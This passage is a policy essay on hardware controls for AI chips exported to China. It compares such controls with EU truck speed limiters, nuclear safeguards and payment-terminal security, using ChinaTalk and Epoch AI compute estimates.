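A haulier can't avoid the EU's speed-limiter rule by switching brands, because every truck of that kind on EU roads has to comply. A rule on American chips doesn't cover every chip a buyer might choose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power Chinese companies get from each source, in H100 equivalents.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share |
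|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

The total of 2.8 million could be as low as 1.8 million or as high as 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's supply, twice ChinaTalk's share. On ChinaTalk's figures, a perfect location check would have affected only the 16% that smugglers supplied, and no American control could reach the 32% that came from Chinese designers.

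Chinese chip designers are still well behind. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei made about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

American controls have some force for now because a buyer who rejects a controlled Nvidia chip has few good alternatives. But a restriction that annoyed legitimate customers would increase demand for Chinese chips, and the extra revenue would help Chinese chipmakers develop better ones.

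### Chips already sold

Growth in computing capacity offsets one of the regulator's problems, the existing chips that lack controls. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, every new chip had a control and nobody retired an old one, uncontrolled chips would make up 40% of total computing power after one year (1 / 2.5), 16% after two and about 6% after three.

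The EU's truck fleet changes much more slowly. It grew by 0.9% in 2024, and its trucks are 14 years old on average. If the EU had applied its limiter rule only to new trucks, trucks without limiters would have been common for well over a decade.

But the old chips would keep working even as their share fell. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. For the median leading chip, 3.9 years passed between its release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so a control introduced in 2027 might not cover most frontier training until about 2031. An owner who only wants to run a finished model could use the old chips for longer.

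O'Gara and colleagues argue that research can't wait until policymakers know exactly which controls they want, because new hardware takes so long to reach the market. Their argument is convincing for basic security features that many controls could use, but weaker for a fixed performance cap, which would soon be out of date.

### How much leakage is tolerable?

Speed limiters can be worthwhile even if a tenth of truck owners disable them, since the rest still drive more slowly. With dangerous AI, one violator might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 30,000 H100s could train a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon. That is 0.15% of the chips shipped by late 2025, so a control could work on more than 99.8% of chips and still fail to prevent the disaster. The group that trained the model could also give copies to others at almost no cost. No transport ministry has had to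 achieve near-perfect compliance, and the vehicle record offers no evidence that a mass-produced device could.

Part of the answer is that thirty thousand missing chips could not easily train one very large model while scattered among 500 buyers. They would have to be brought together in a single cluster, which would need 60 megawatts, and a government could use other methods to look for it. In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that enforcement broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. That aim is sensible for a government trying to slow a rival, because every chip it keeps from the rival helps a little.

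The answer is much less convincing if the aim is to stop anyone from ever building a particular model. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed, and a cluster of 3,000 chips would use only about 6 megawatts. Running an already trained model takes even fewer chips. A government that believed one such model could kill millions of people would have to protect the model from theft and prepare for its misuse, since chip controls could only delay the danger.

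### Nuclear seals and payment terminals

Nuclear inspections may look like a better model than trucks because their designers expected governments to cheat. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify it. Inspectors count the material, seal containers and install cameras. Large AI data centres, like nuclear facilities, are few and hard to move. Rehman cites nuclear practice in calling for surprise audits of chips.

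For an agreement between the United States and China, the nuclear inspection system is a better guide than the tachograph. However, it depends on countries agreeing to admit inspectors, and no treaty gives anyone the right to inspect AI chips. A seal also can't stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors in December 2002, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

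The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. That amount doesn't change from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year. Chips also have a much larger commercial market than plutonium. Thousands of companies buy, rent and resell AI chips for ordinary work, and their complaints about faults, repairs and cost will resemble those of hauliers more than those of nuclear plant operators.

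Payment terminals are closer to AI chips as hardware. A terminal holds secret keys that would be valuable to a thief, and it sits in a shop that its designer does not control. Modern terminals erase those keys when they detect an intrusion, much as flexHEG's enclosure would disable an accelerator. CNAS notes that such security hardware is common in finance, and that many video games use a security chip called a trusted platform module to prevent cheating.

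A payment terminal is useless if the bank refuses its transactions, and a player who fails a game's check can't join the online match. An AI chip, however, can train a model with no outside connection. A run licence would try to make the chip depend on outside approval too.

Shopkeepers also mostly want their terminals to be secure, because fraud loses them money and customers. Many truck owners would rather not have emission controls, and a company that wants unrestricted computing power would feel the same about a chip limit. Engineers can borrow the terminal's design, but the long record of how reluctant vehicle owners behave is better evidence of how people will treat a device they don't want.
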